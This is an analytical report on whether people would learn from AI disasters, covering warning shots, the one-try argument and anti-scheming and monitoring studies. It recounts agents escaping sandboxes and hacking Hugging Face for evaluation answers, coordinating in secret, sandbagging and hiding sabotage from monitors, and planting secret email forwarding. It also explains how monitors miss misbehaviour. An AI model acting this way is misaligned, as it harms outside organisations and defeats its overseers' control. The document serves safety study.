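The reply is right about the vaccines, but most of the useful experience was recent. After SARS broke out in 2002 and MERS in 2012, researchers studied the coronaviruses that cause them. They learned how to hold the spike protein, which these viruses use to enter cells, in the shape that best trains the immune system, so vaccine designers could start as soon as Chinese scientists published the new virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Volunteers received the first experimental doses in March, and Britain approved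 a fully tested vaccine in December.

Places with recent experience of an epidemic also reacted faster. After SARS, Taiwan set up a command centre for epidemics, and several officials who had dealt with SARS were still in government in 2020. After a serious MERS outbreak in 2015, South Korea changed its laws so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency, and it approved its first Covid-19 test in early February 2020. Covid-19 arrived 17 years after SARS and 5 years after MERS, when both places still had people who remembered the earlier outbreak and institutions created in response to it. By contrast, the 1918 flu pandemic was a century in the past, and most people knew about it only from books, if at all.

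Preparing for the next pandemic is also easier than giving up the work that might cause one. Some virologists do gain-of-function research, in which they make viruses more infectious or more deadly to learn how they might evolve naturally. A laboratory accident with such a virus could start a pandemic. Nobody has established whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory or from animals, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance of a laboratory origin should have led governments to ban the riskiest experiments. In August 2025, they wrote that this research was continuing "largely unfettered" around the world, and that the subject had become so political that a ban might be harder than before.

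Governments have taken some steps to limit dangerous virus research. In 2014, after American government laboratories mishandled samples of anthrax and bird flu, the United States stopped funding experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The accidents had killed nobody. In 2017, the government replaced the pause with a system of review. In May 2025, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries with poor oversight, and a suspension of such funding at home until a new policy was ready. This order came more than five years after the Covid-19 pandemic began, and it did not apply to other governments or to most privately funded work.

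The severity of a disaster is a poor guide to how strongly people will respond to it. A few accidents that harmed nobody led within months to a three-year pause in research, because everyone agreed on what had happened and who was responsible. A pandemic that killed millions had a slower and more divisive effect on the same research, because people disagreed about its cause. Survivors of an AI disaster might find it just as hard to agree on the cause, especially if the computers that held the evidence no longer worked.

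### Whether an AI disaster would be a clear warning

Yudkowsky and Soares think any AI disaster that people survive would probably come from a system much weaker than a superintelligence, because a superintelligence would not attack until it was sure to win and would leave nobody to learn from the attack. People could draw the wrong lesson from a weaker system's failure. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, for example, AI companies could blame the terrorist and say the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, they could say a more intelligent one would have seen through the trick.

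Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that danger would increase visibly. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. AIs have already lied, tried to escape and tried to blackmail people in laboratory tests, and they say this caused little public concern. Each new attempt is slightly more competent than the last but seems less newsworthy. NASA engineers became used to O-ring erosion in much the same way.

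Other critics of waiting for a warning shot have listed the conditions it would have to meet. It must come early enough for governments to act, make a strong impression, happen suddenly and surprise people. People must then blame AI for it and want to stop more powerful systems rather than demand better ones for defence. Someone must also have a workable policy ready. The table applies most of these conditions to three kinds of disaster. The entries are rough judgements, and those for a failed takeover are the most speculative.

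| Condition | Pandemic from an AI-designed virus | Cyberattack that cuts off power or water | Failed takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early enough to act on | Only if governments can still function | Probably | Uncertain |
| Strong impression | Yes | Only if it disrupts daily life | Yes |
| Sudden | Yes | Less so if smaller attacks come first | Probably |
| Surprising | Yes | Only if it is unusually severe | Yes |
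| People blame AI | Doubtful | Probably | Probably |
| People turn against more powerful AI | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably, unless other AIs helped to stop it |

A less sophisticated cyberattack can make a much greater impression on the public than a more sophisticated one. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, and few people outside the security industry remember it. In 2021, criminals used a simpler attack against the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then shut down its pipeline. The attack did no physical damage, but motorists queued for petrol and the White House became involved.

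If a disaster had to meet six conditions and had an independent 70% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all six only about 12% of the time. But there might be more than one disaster, and with ten, the chance that at least one met all six conditions would be about 71%. This is too optimistic, because people who had lived through nine AI disasters would be less surprised by the tenth. Even so, the number of failures before a successful takeover matters a great deal.

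One sceptic about sudden takeovers expects many failed attempts. Planning to defeat humanity is much easier than doing it, and some AIs will be overconfident, just as some highly intelligent people are. The most overconfident one will attack first. Suppose a thousand hostile AIs each estimate how many years of preparation they need. Their guesses average ten years, which is the right answer, with a standard deviation of two. If the guesses are independent, the lowest will be about 3.5 years on average, so the first attack will come far too early. With ten AIs it would come after about 6.9 years, and with three after about 8.3.

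The guesses might not be independent, however. Many AIs could be copies of one model or have learned from similar data, and would then make similar mistakes. If half of the variance came from errors that all thousand AIs shared, the first attack would come after about 5.4 years on average. An AI might also refuse to act until it was almost certain of winning. And if each new model were much more capable than the last, a later one might be able to win before an earlier one became impatient enough to try. The argument is strongest if AI improves gradually and many different developers build it.

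*Will there be warning shots?* also predicts that any survivable attack would come from a weaker AI. The disagreement is mainly about how people would respond. The sceptic finds it absurd that humanity would survive several attempts at world conquest and carry on as before. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed about 3,000 people, governments changed airport security for decades. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a different lesson from the same attacks. The United States responded partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some American officials already wanted to. A frightened public may support strong action, but the people who already have a plan will decide what that action is.

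Nuclear power offers a closer comparison with a ban on AI. Italians voted against it in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and by 1990 Italy had closed all its reactors. A later government tried to bring nuclear power back, but voters rejected this in June 2011, three months after the accident at Fukushima in Japan. In 2025, the government approved a draft law to allow it again. Italy has gone without nuclear power for more than a generation, which is longer than the flood study would suggest. But Fukushima reminded Italians of the danger 25 years after Chernobyl, and Italy could buy electricity from neighbours that had kept their reactors. A country that gave up AI would have fewer ways to share in its benefits.

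The events of 2026 are a small test of how governments and companies respond to alarming behaviour by AI. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. This was months before AI agents broke into another company's systems in July, so it was not a reaction to the break-in. In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord may partly reflect the summer's incidents, but it is voluntary and has no legal force, so it falls far short of a ban. These events are weak evidence of how people would respond to a disaster that killed thousands, and they are far too recent to show how long any new caution will last.

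### Whether safety work could make the first disaster worse

If people learn mainly from disasters, preventing small ones might leave them unprepared for a large one. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne illustrate a version of this worry in *AI Safety* with a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher before she falls, so she would die instead of breaking a few bones.

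They then apply the example to AI. The argument has four premises:

1. An AI safety failure will certainly happen at some point. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety work delays the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things go worse.

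Together, these premises imply that people should not do the safety work. The philosophers present this as a puzzle and ask readers which premise to reject. They do not object to safety in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not lead anyone to build more dangerous ones.

Failure might not be certain if safety could improve faster than AI becomes more dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it could, for three reasons. Safety measures depend on fallible people, such as programmers and regulators. Near-perfect safety is also much harder to achieve than destruction, which requires no precision. And even if protective and destructive abilities grew equally fast, one would sometimes get ahead of the other, and a catastrophe could happen if the destructive ones led even briefly. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they do not establish that a catastrophic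 failure is certain, particularly if people might stop building more powerful systems.

Another response is to reduce the damage. Handles fixed to the cliff would make a fall less likely, and the climber could grab them to slow herself if she fell. Cappelen and his co-authors accept that adding them could be a great idea even if she then climbed higher. Much therefore depends on the kind of safety work. Training that makes a chatbot more reliable may resemble chalk, since it helps companies sell the product and pay for a more powerful one. Better shutdown systems, or a store of food and medicine, are more like handles.

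The argument also covers only the first failure. The philosophers describe a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and finally a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should obviously do so, even though the first successful attack will then be larger. But the philosophers say AI may be different, because an early disaster might lead people to take precautions that prevent later ones. The argument against safety work therefore depends on people learning from disasters and continuing to act on what they learned.

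A simple calculation can show how much they would have to learn. Suppose that without safety work, an early AI failure kills d people and then leads society to give up advanced AI for good with probability b. If society carries on, a later failure kills D people. With safety work, the early failure does not happen, and the work also has a probability s of preventing the later one. Expected deaths are

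d + (1 − b)D without safety work, and (1 − s)D with it.

Withholding safety work saves lives only if

b > s + d/D.

If the early failure kills 10,000 people and the later one 100 million, the ratio of deaths, d/D, is only 0.0001. The decision then depends almost entirely on whether b, the chance that the early failure permanently ends advanced AI, is greater than s, the chance that safety work prevents the later disaster. If safety work cannot prevent the later disaster, s is zero, and even a tiny chance of a permanent halt would justify withholding the work. If safety work has a 20% chance of success, withholding it would be justified only if the early failure had more than a 20% chance of ending advanced AI permanently.

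The history of other disasters suggests that b is small. NASA returned to its old habits within 17 years, and the founders of Czech villages went back to the river in the second generation. A temporary halt would by itself only postpone the larger disaster, but researchers could use the extra time to make it less likely. A society could also learn from small failures without letting 10,000 people die, by recording near misses and running realistic tests, as aviation does.

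Cappelen and colleagues also consider whether a severe disaster would teach people more than a mild one. If so, safety work might be worthwhile even if it only delayed failure, because the eventual catastrophe would be bad enough to make the survivors give up advanced AI for ever. They call this idea somewhat naive but admit that they have no decisive argument against it. Virus research gives some support to their doubts, since a pandemic that killed millions did not quickly lead to a ban on the experiments that some people blamed for it.

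## Whether safety lessons from one AI hold for the next

Survivors might keep every record, remember the disaster clearly and still build a second superintelligence that goes wrong. They will have learned about alignment by watching particular AIs. The next one may be more capable, its makers may train it differently, and it may recognise the tests that exposed faults in earlier ones.

### The one-try argument

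Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can only practise alignment on AIs too weak to defeat them. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quoted in Steven Adler's review of the same name, describes a gap between "before" and "after". Before the gap, an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist changes to its goals, so its makers can try another method when one fails. After the gap, an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed, so the methods "need to work after the gap, on the first try".

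Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, compares this to landing a spacecraft on Mars. Engineers can only approximate Martian conditions on Earth, and NASA seems to have lost its Mars Polar Lander because of a problem its engineers hadn't anticipated. But NASA could pay for another attempt, whereas a failure with superintelligence might leave nobody to make one. Nuclear engineers also know the exact rate of neutron multiplication at which a reaction runs out of control, but nobody has a comparable number for where AI becomes dangerous.

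Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people could solve alignment by trial and error, as they have solved many other problems, if the errors were survivable. A system that detected misalignment early and shut the AI down might allow more attempts. Adler replies that this system would itself have to work the first time, but he is torn because he thinks extra safeguards should help somewhat.

How much multiple safeguards help depends on whether they fail together. If an alignment method and a shutdown system each have an independent 20% chance of failing, both fail only 4% of the time. If any AI that escaped the first would also escape the second, the chance that both fail is 20%.

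Survivors who had aligned their first superintelligence would already have a method that had worked on an AI past the gap. Those who had defeated a hostile AI could study its weights for decades, but they would still be learning from an AI that had not crossed it.

### Learning one model at a time

The usual reply is that capabilities rise in steps, so developers can test on each model the methods they will need for the next. Suppose a method stops working at some level of ability that is equally likely to lie anywhere between today's models and the first AI that could defeat humanity. If ten models cover that distance in equal steps, there is a 90% chance the method fails on one of the first nine, while developers can still correct it. With a hundred models, the chance rises to 99%.

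Survivors who inherited good instructions for building AI might need fewer steps than the first time, going from no AI to a near-superintelligence in one or two projects. If the whole progression took only two models, the chance of seeing the method fail in time would be 50%.

The reply also assumes that gaining the ability to defeat humanity is just another increase in capability. If a hostile AI waits to attack until it expects to win, its behaviour could change for a reason that did not apply to any earlier model.

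Good behaviour by an AI that could plausibly win is still some evidence that it is safe. Suppose people think it 50% likely that such an AI is safe, 25% likely that it is hostile but patient, and 25% likely that it is hostile and rash enough to attack early. If it doesn't attack, they can rule out the last possibility, and the chance that it is safe rises to 67%. But if every hostile AI would be patient, people would learn nothing by waiting. And even if this AI is safe, a slightly more capable one might not be.

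### Fixes tried on more than one model

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, published a study on training AI models not to scheme, which means secretly pursuing aims their makers did not intend. They taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions, such as hiding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% of test cases for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

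This is good evidence that one method can work on two models, but weaker evidence about successors, because both models belonged to the same generation and each was trained with the method directly. OpenAI also reported that rare but serious failures remained, and that the models might have behaved better partly because they had become better at recognising tests.

A simple calculation shows how much recognition could matter. Let t be the rate of covert actions when a model doesn't know it is in a test, and a the share of tests it recognises. If it always behaves well in those, testers will measure a rate of

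(1 − a)t.

Test recognition alone could explain o3's fall in covert actions from 13% to 0.4% only if the trained model recognised about 97% of the tests and the untrained one recognised none, which seems unlikely. But if the trained model recognised 80%, its true rate would be 2%, and the training would have cut covert actions about sixfold rather than thirtyfold. More capable models will probably recognise more tests, so a training method could seem to work better with each generation even if it didn't.

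Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) came closer to testing whether fixes carry over in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, look for training methods to reduce ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, seeking power and telling users what they want to hear. For up to two days, the agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and saw its scores on several tests.

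The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had never seen, and on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. Each larger model still had to go through the training, so only the method carried over. This is encouraging, but later models aren't just larger, and a superintelligence would differ from today's models in much more than size.

When the agents worked against only one test, the improvement did not generalise. Survivors of a single AI disaster would have a similar problem, because they could easily design training that prevented the behaviour that caused it and little else. They would need to test for related faults that had not yet hurt anyone.

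In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 help align a slightly more capable model by choosing its training data. That model was an early version of Opus 4.8, which had received some of its alignment training but not most of it. The two models scored 156 and 158 on an index that combines many tests of ability. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples.

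Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this, because Sonnet 5 tried its ideas on the same model it was aligning and could discard the failures. The makers of a superintelligence might not get 50 attempts. The study also did not test whether the improvements would last through the long further training on other tasks that a commercial model would normally receive.

Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research could fall behind because the most serious faults may appear only when an AI works for several days, so each experiment takes much longer than a quick test of ability. They also found cheating in 39 of their automated researchers' 1,601 attempts, although none of their reported results came from those 39.

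### A better-behaved model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), in simulations of more than 54,000 internal tasks, the company's monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was also harder to check, because it had more control over its written reasoning, the text that a model produces while working through a problem, and was less likely to include anything incriminating.

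When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes hid sabotage. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which the company had told the model to hide. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was concealing messages inside ordinary text.

A drop in flags is less reassuring if the monitors also catch a smaller share of misbehaviour. Suppose they used to detect 90% of serious misbehaviour and now detect 60%. If flags halve, the true rate of serious misbehaviour falls only to 0.5 × 0.9/0.6, or 75% of its old level. OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better aligned, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is harder to judge.

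Reading a model's reasoning was one of the main safety methods of 2025, and the anti-scheming study depended on it. Such a method can stop working when engineers change the next model's design for unrelated reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra used looped transformers, which run the same layers of a network several times, so they can do more work between written words. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

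GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have been worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within the limits of what it was authorised to do. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within those limits in internal tests. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had said that GPT-6 Astra was better at this than its predecessor. The improvement did not reliably carry over to a model that was presumably very similar. However, OpenAI found the problem before release, which is how learning one model at a time should work.

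### Apollo 1 and the alchemists

People who survive a failure may learn little from it if they cannot find its cause. *Will there be warning shots?* compares two groups who worked with dangerous things, one of which was NASA's engineers. In January 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. The engineers understood every component of the spacecraft. They traced the probable source to a wire with worn insulation near a leaking coolant pipe, and worked out that pure oxygen and flammable materials had fed the fire while air pressure held the hatch shut. They changed the design, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded.

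Alchemists also saw colleagues go mad. The cause was mercury poisoning, but the alchemists could not tell which of their many substances was responsible, so they did not know what to stop using.

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies are more like the alchemists. When a model misbehaves, its makers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding what went wrong inside it. Their example is chatbot flattery, which was still a problem in August 2025, months after well-publicised cases in which users had developed psychosis or killed themselves. They also argue that NASA could learn from the fire because it was a careful organisation that already had a nearly working spacecraft. A field much further from success might suffer the same loss and learn nothing useful.

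### OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's experience in 2026 tests that comparison. In July, its agents escaped from isolated computers during an evaluation of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were mainly looking for answers to the evaluation.

The first signs appeared in May, when agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began leaving messages for one another. A team at the company noticed messages and forbidden internet access later that month, but the managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand the significance of what the team had seen. Staff finished rebuilding the affected system on 8 July, and agents regained internet access the same day. The attack on Hugging Face began within days, and OpenAI did not notice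 suspicious activity until 19 July.

Besides retraining the model, the company found that no model it had ever tested could solve 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages were among these 198. Agents rarely gave up, and those that spent longest on a task sometimes tried increasingly risky methods. Earlier training had also rewarded them for complicated forms of cheating. Some agents, however, refused to join the attack.

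OpenAI also found that it had left existing safeguards unused. Running the model with the instructions and software that customers get reduced its tendency to attack computer systems by a factor of more than a hundred. Monitors that read the agents' reasoning could have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, but nobody had turned them on for these evaluations.

OpenAI falls somewhere between NASA and the alchemists. It identified several conditions it could change, and its failure to use the monitors was as specific a fault as a worn wire. But it was much less certain why the model behaved as it did. It saw cheating increase during training and thought this might have contributed, but it did not find the cause in the weights. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the company regarded the breach as a failure of alignment as much as of security, though the security failure was much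 easier to trace.

### What OpenAI fixed and what happened again

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet, then let projects resume one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for the latest models it intended to release. It isolated its test computers more strictly, required monitoring of advanced models whenever they used tools in training or evaluation, and clarified who could stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff had to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI also began rewarding models for stopping safely when a task was impossible.

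On 20 September, an agent in a training run escaped again and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any escape, according to the report quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*. The first assumption was wrong, but monitoring did flag the escape within 15 minutes. An automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

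| Weakness in July | What OpenAI changed | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could get out of isolated computers | Stricter isolation | An agent got out in September through a different gap |
| No monitors on the evaluations | Monitoring of advanced models that use tools | Monitors detected the September escape within 15 minutes |
| Staff were slow to recognise and act on warnings | Clearer rules and automatic alerts | The run continued for more than two hours after the alert |
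| Agents persisted with impossible tasks | Rewards for stopping safely | Too little public evidence to judge |

Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the earlier improvements were not enough. Based on the table, OpenAI seems to have learned to detect an escape before it learned to prevent or stop one. That is useful progress, since the July activity had gone on for weeks, but two hours could be far too long with a much more capable AI.

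The September training had also correctly penalised the behaviour, but the agent did it anyway. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model and paused training, evaluation and other uses of tools for its most capable models.

OpenAI resumed training its frontier models on 1 October with internet access blocked, after teams of AI agents had attacked its defences and found previously unknown flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that a pilot review by Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found several more weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by late October.

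In another incident, a safety measure may have caused a new fault. An OpenAI agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI disclosed this on 18 November and said the behaviour might have come from training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the company as saying that it was uncertain. Chen and colleagues had anticipated this kind of problem, and in their Sonnet 5 experiment they rejected any training data that reduced one fault but made another significantly worse.

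OpenAI also turns observed failures into new tests, as it did after pausing internal use of a model designed for very long tasks. This helps stop old failures from returning, but how well it guards against new kinds depends on how varied the tests are.

Other developers can learn only from the incidents they hear about. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, most of the evidence stayed with the company and the authorities. A collapse at that point could have destroyed the evidence, because survivors elsewhere would have had no copy.

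### The same mistakes at other companies

Anthropic made similar mistakes. In July, Mousicos (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations because the company had set up evaluations wrongly. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, described a fourth case of unauthorised access, which the company found in September. That case may have happened much earlier, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's fixes had failed. Meta has also disclosed that its models reached real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

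Trajectory Labs, a company outside Google, was studying how AI agents react to impossible tasks. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account that relies on the news site BleepingComputer, says the company repeatedly told the agents never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 of them began probing the live website of Epoch AI for confidential answers. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs said the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

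OpenAI had published its finding about impossible tasks two months earlier. If the account is accurate, the finding also applied to another company's model, so at least one lesson about how AIs behave seems to have carried over. However, the agents could still reach a real website, so the lesson about isolating such tests did not carry over. Understanding a danger in general may therefore help survivors less than they would hope, since each new laboratory has to build its own safeguards correctly.

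Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. This number is weak evidence that models were getting worse, because companies had begun looking much harder for incidents, but it does suggest that the well-known breaches were not isolated accidents.

The same behaviour could do more damage in a more capable model. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes Dario Amodei, who warned in September that a group of agents with similar faults might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei heads a competing company, and his forecast may be wrong. But if developers halved the number of escapes with each generation and each escape became more than twice as harmful, the expected damage would still grow.

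### Traits that pass from model to model

Models can also inherit behaviour without anyone intending it. Companies often use one model to write or select training data for another, and the new model can pick up the old one's habits. Some of these habits can pass through data that seems unrelated to them.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists to leave only numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on them. The copy named owls as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards. In a similar experiment, a misaligned model wrote the numbers, and the researchers removed those with sinister associations, such as 666. The copy trained on the remaining numbers still gave some misaligned answers.

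The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting weights, and a short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose that both models start from the same weights and that extra training has changed the teacher's by a small amount, d. On a given input, the teacher's output then differs from the original by about Jd, where J is a matrix describing how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small step towards copying that output, under a squared-error measure, its weights change by

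s = ηJᵀJd,

where η is a small positive number. The product of the two changes is

s · d = η|Jd|²,

which cannot be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change in weights, and usually moves towards it, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. If the two models start from different weights, the same change can mean something quite different in each, and the argument no longer works.

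The result matters most to survivors who still have old weights. Suppose they defeated a hostile AI, then used a copy of it to write harmless-looking exercises for training another model that started from the same initial weights. They could read every exercise, find nothing wrong and still pass on some of the hostile AI's aims. A model trained from new random weights would be much less likely to pick up aims this way, though it could still learn from any openly harmful text the old AI wrote.

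An aligned model could pass on good traits in the same way, but this would not show that those traits would hold in a more capable successor.

### What an AI might learn from a record of catastrophe

People may also pass on bad behaviour by writing about it. A language model learns from text how characters, including AIs, tend to behave. If nearly every story about a powerful AI ends in betrayal, a model that learns it is a powerful AI may become more likely to betray people.

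Experiments give this idea some support. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model on invented documents that discussed an AI's tendency to cheat but did not demonstrate how. The model then cheated more often. Later safety training removed the worst behaviour, but milder effects remained.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text containing different amounts of discussion about AI. Adding documents about misaligned AIs increased misaligned answers, while adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced them from 45% to 9%. Further training weakened both effects but did not remove them. These were small models answering test questions, so the numbers are a poor guide to what a superintelligence would do. However, OpenAI also says that changes to the initial training data helped make Astra better aligned.

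Survivors of a failed takeover would therefore face a conflict, because their descendants would need to know what happened, but an AI trained on their books would learn from the same accounts. The 20-volume archive of safety knowledge would have little effect by itself, since it would make up only 0.0002% of a library of ten million books. But a catastrophe would also inspire novels, sermons, memoirs and school lessons. If these made up 1% of the library, they would contain about 13 billion tokens, and filtering out the archive would leave nearly all of that text in the training data.

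People who had lived well with an aligned superintelligence would instead leave many written examples of an AI helping people and accepting correction, and a new model could learn from these. Survivors of a misaligned superintelligence, who most need to warn their descendants, are therefore also likely to leave the worst training data.

Histories should still cover the catastrophe, because later generations could not maintain a ban or recognise a familiar danger if nobody had told them about the first AI. Archivists could label their accounts as material for people, so that developers would know to leave them out of early training. They could also describe occasions when AIs had refused to do harm, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July. Detailed descriptions of how people caught the first AI need more care, because a later AI could use them to avoid detection.

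Filtering would also have drawbacks. A model that knew nothing about misaligned AI would be a poor assistant for safety research, and a superintelligence might work out from ruins and missing books that something had happened. Developers could add accounts of the catastrophe after training the model to behave well, but nobody knows whether that would be enough to keep a superintelligence behaving well.

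### A result that would show lessons carry over

The best evidence would come from settling on a method before the next model exists. Researchers would write down what they had learned from one generation, predict which faults the next would have and how often, and give these lessons and predictions to independent testers. The testers would apply the method unchanged to the next two or three generations, including models from other companies and with different designs. They would compare these models with similar ones trained without it, and test both groups again after long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

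Chen and colleagues have proposed training an AI on the history of past models to forecast faults in the next one. If it correctly predicted new faults, and not just the continuation of old ones, that would be strong evidence that people understood why models misbehaved. If it kept missing new faults, even a long series of successful fixes would be less reassuring.

Detecting rare faults would require very large tests. If testers see no failures in n independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that it was below one in 10,000, they would need around 30,000 trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use closely enough that the models could not detect the test, or the result would apply only to how models behave when they detect one.

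A different experiment could test whether written lessons would help people after a collapse. Researchers could give an archive of safety knowledge to capable engineers who had never worked on alignment, then have them train small models without outside help and look for faults the researchers had planted. A second team would do the same without the archive. If the first team found many more faults, the archive would have helped even without anyone to explain it.

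Both experiments would still use AIs that could not defeat humanity. To test the one-try argument more directly, testers could put models in a closed simulation, give them what looked like a real chance to take control, and vary how likely success appeared. The argument would be somewhat weaker if the models behaved just as well when they expected to win as when they expected to lose, provided the testers could show that the models had believed the scenario.
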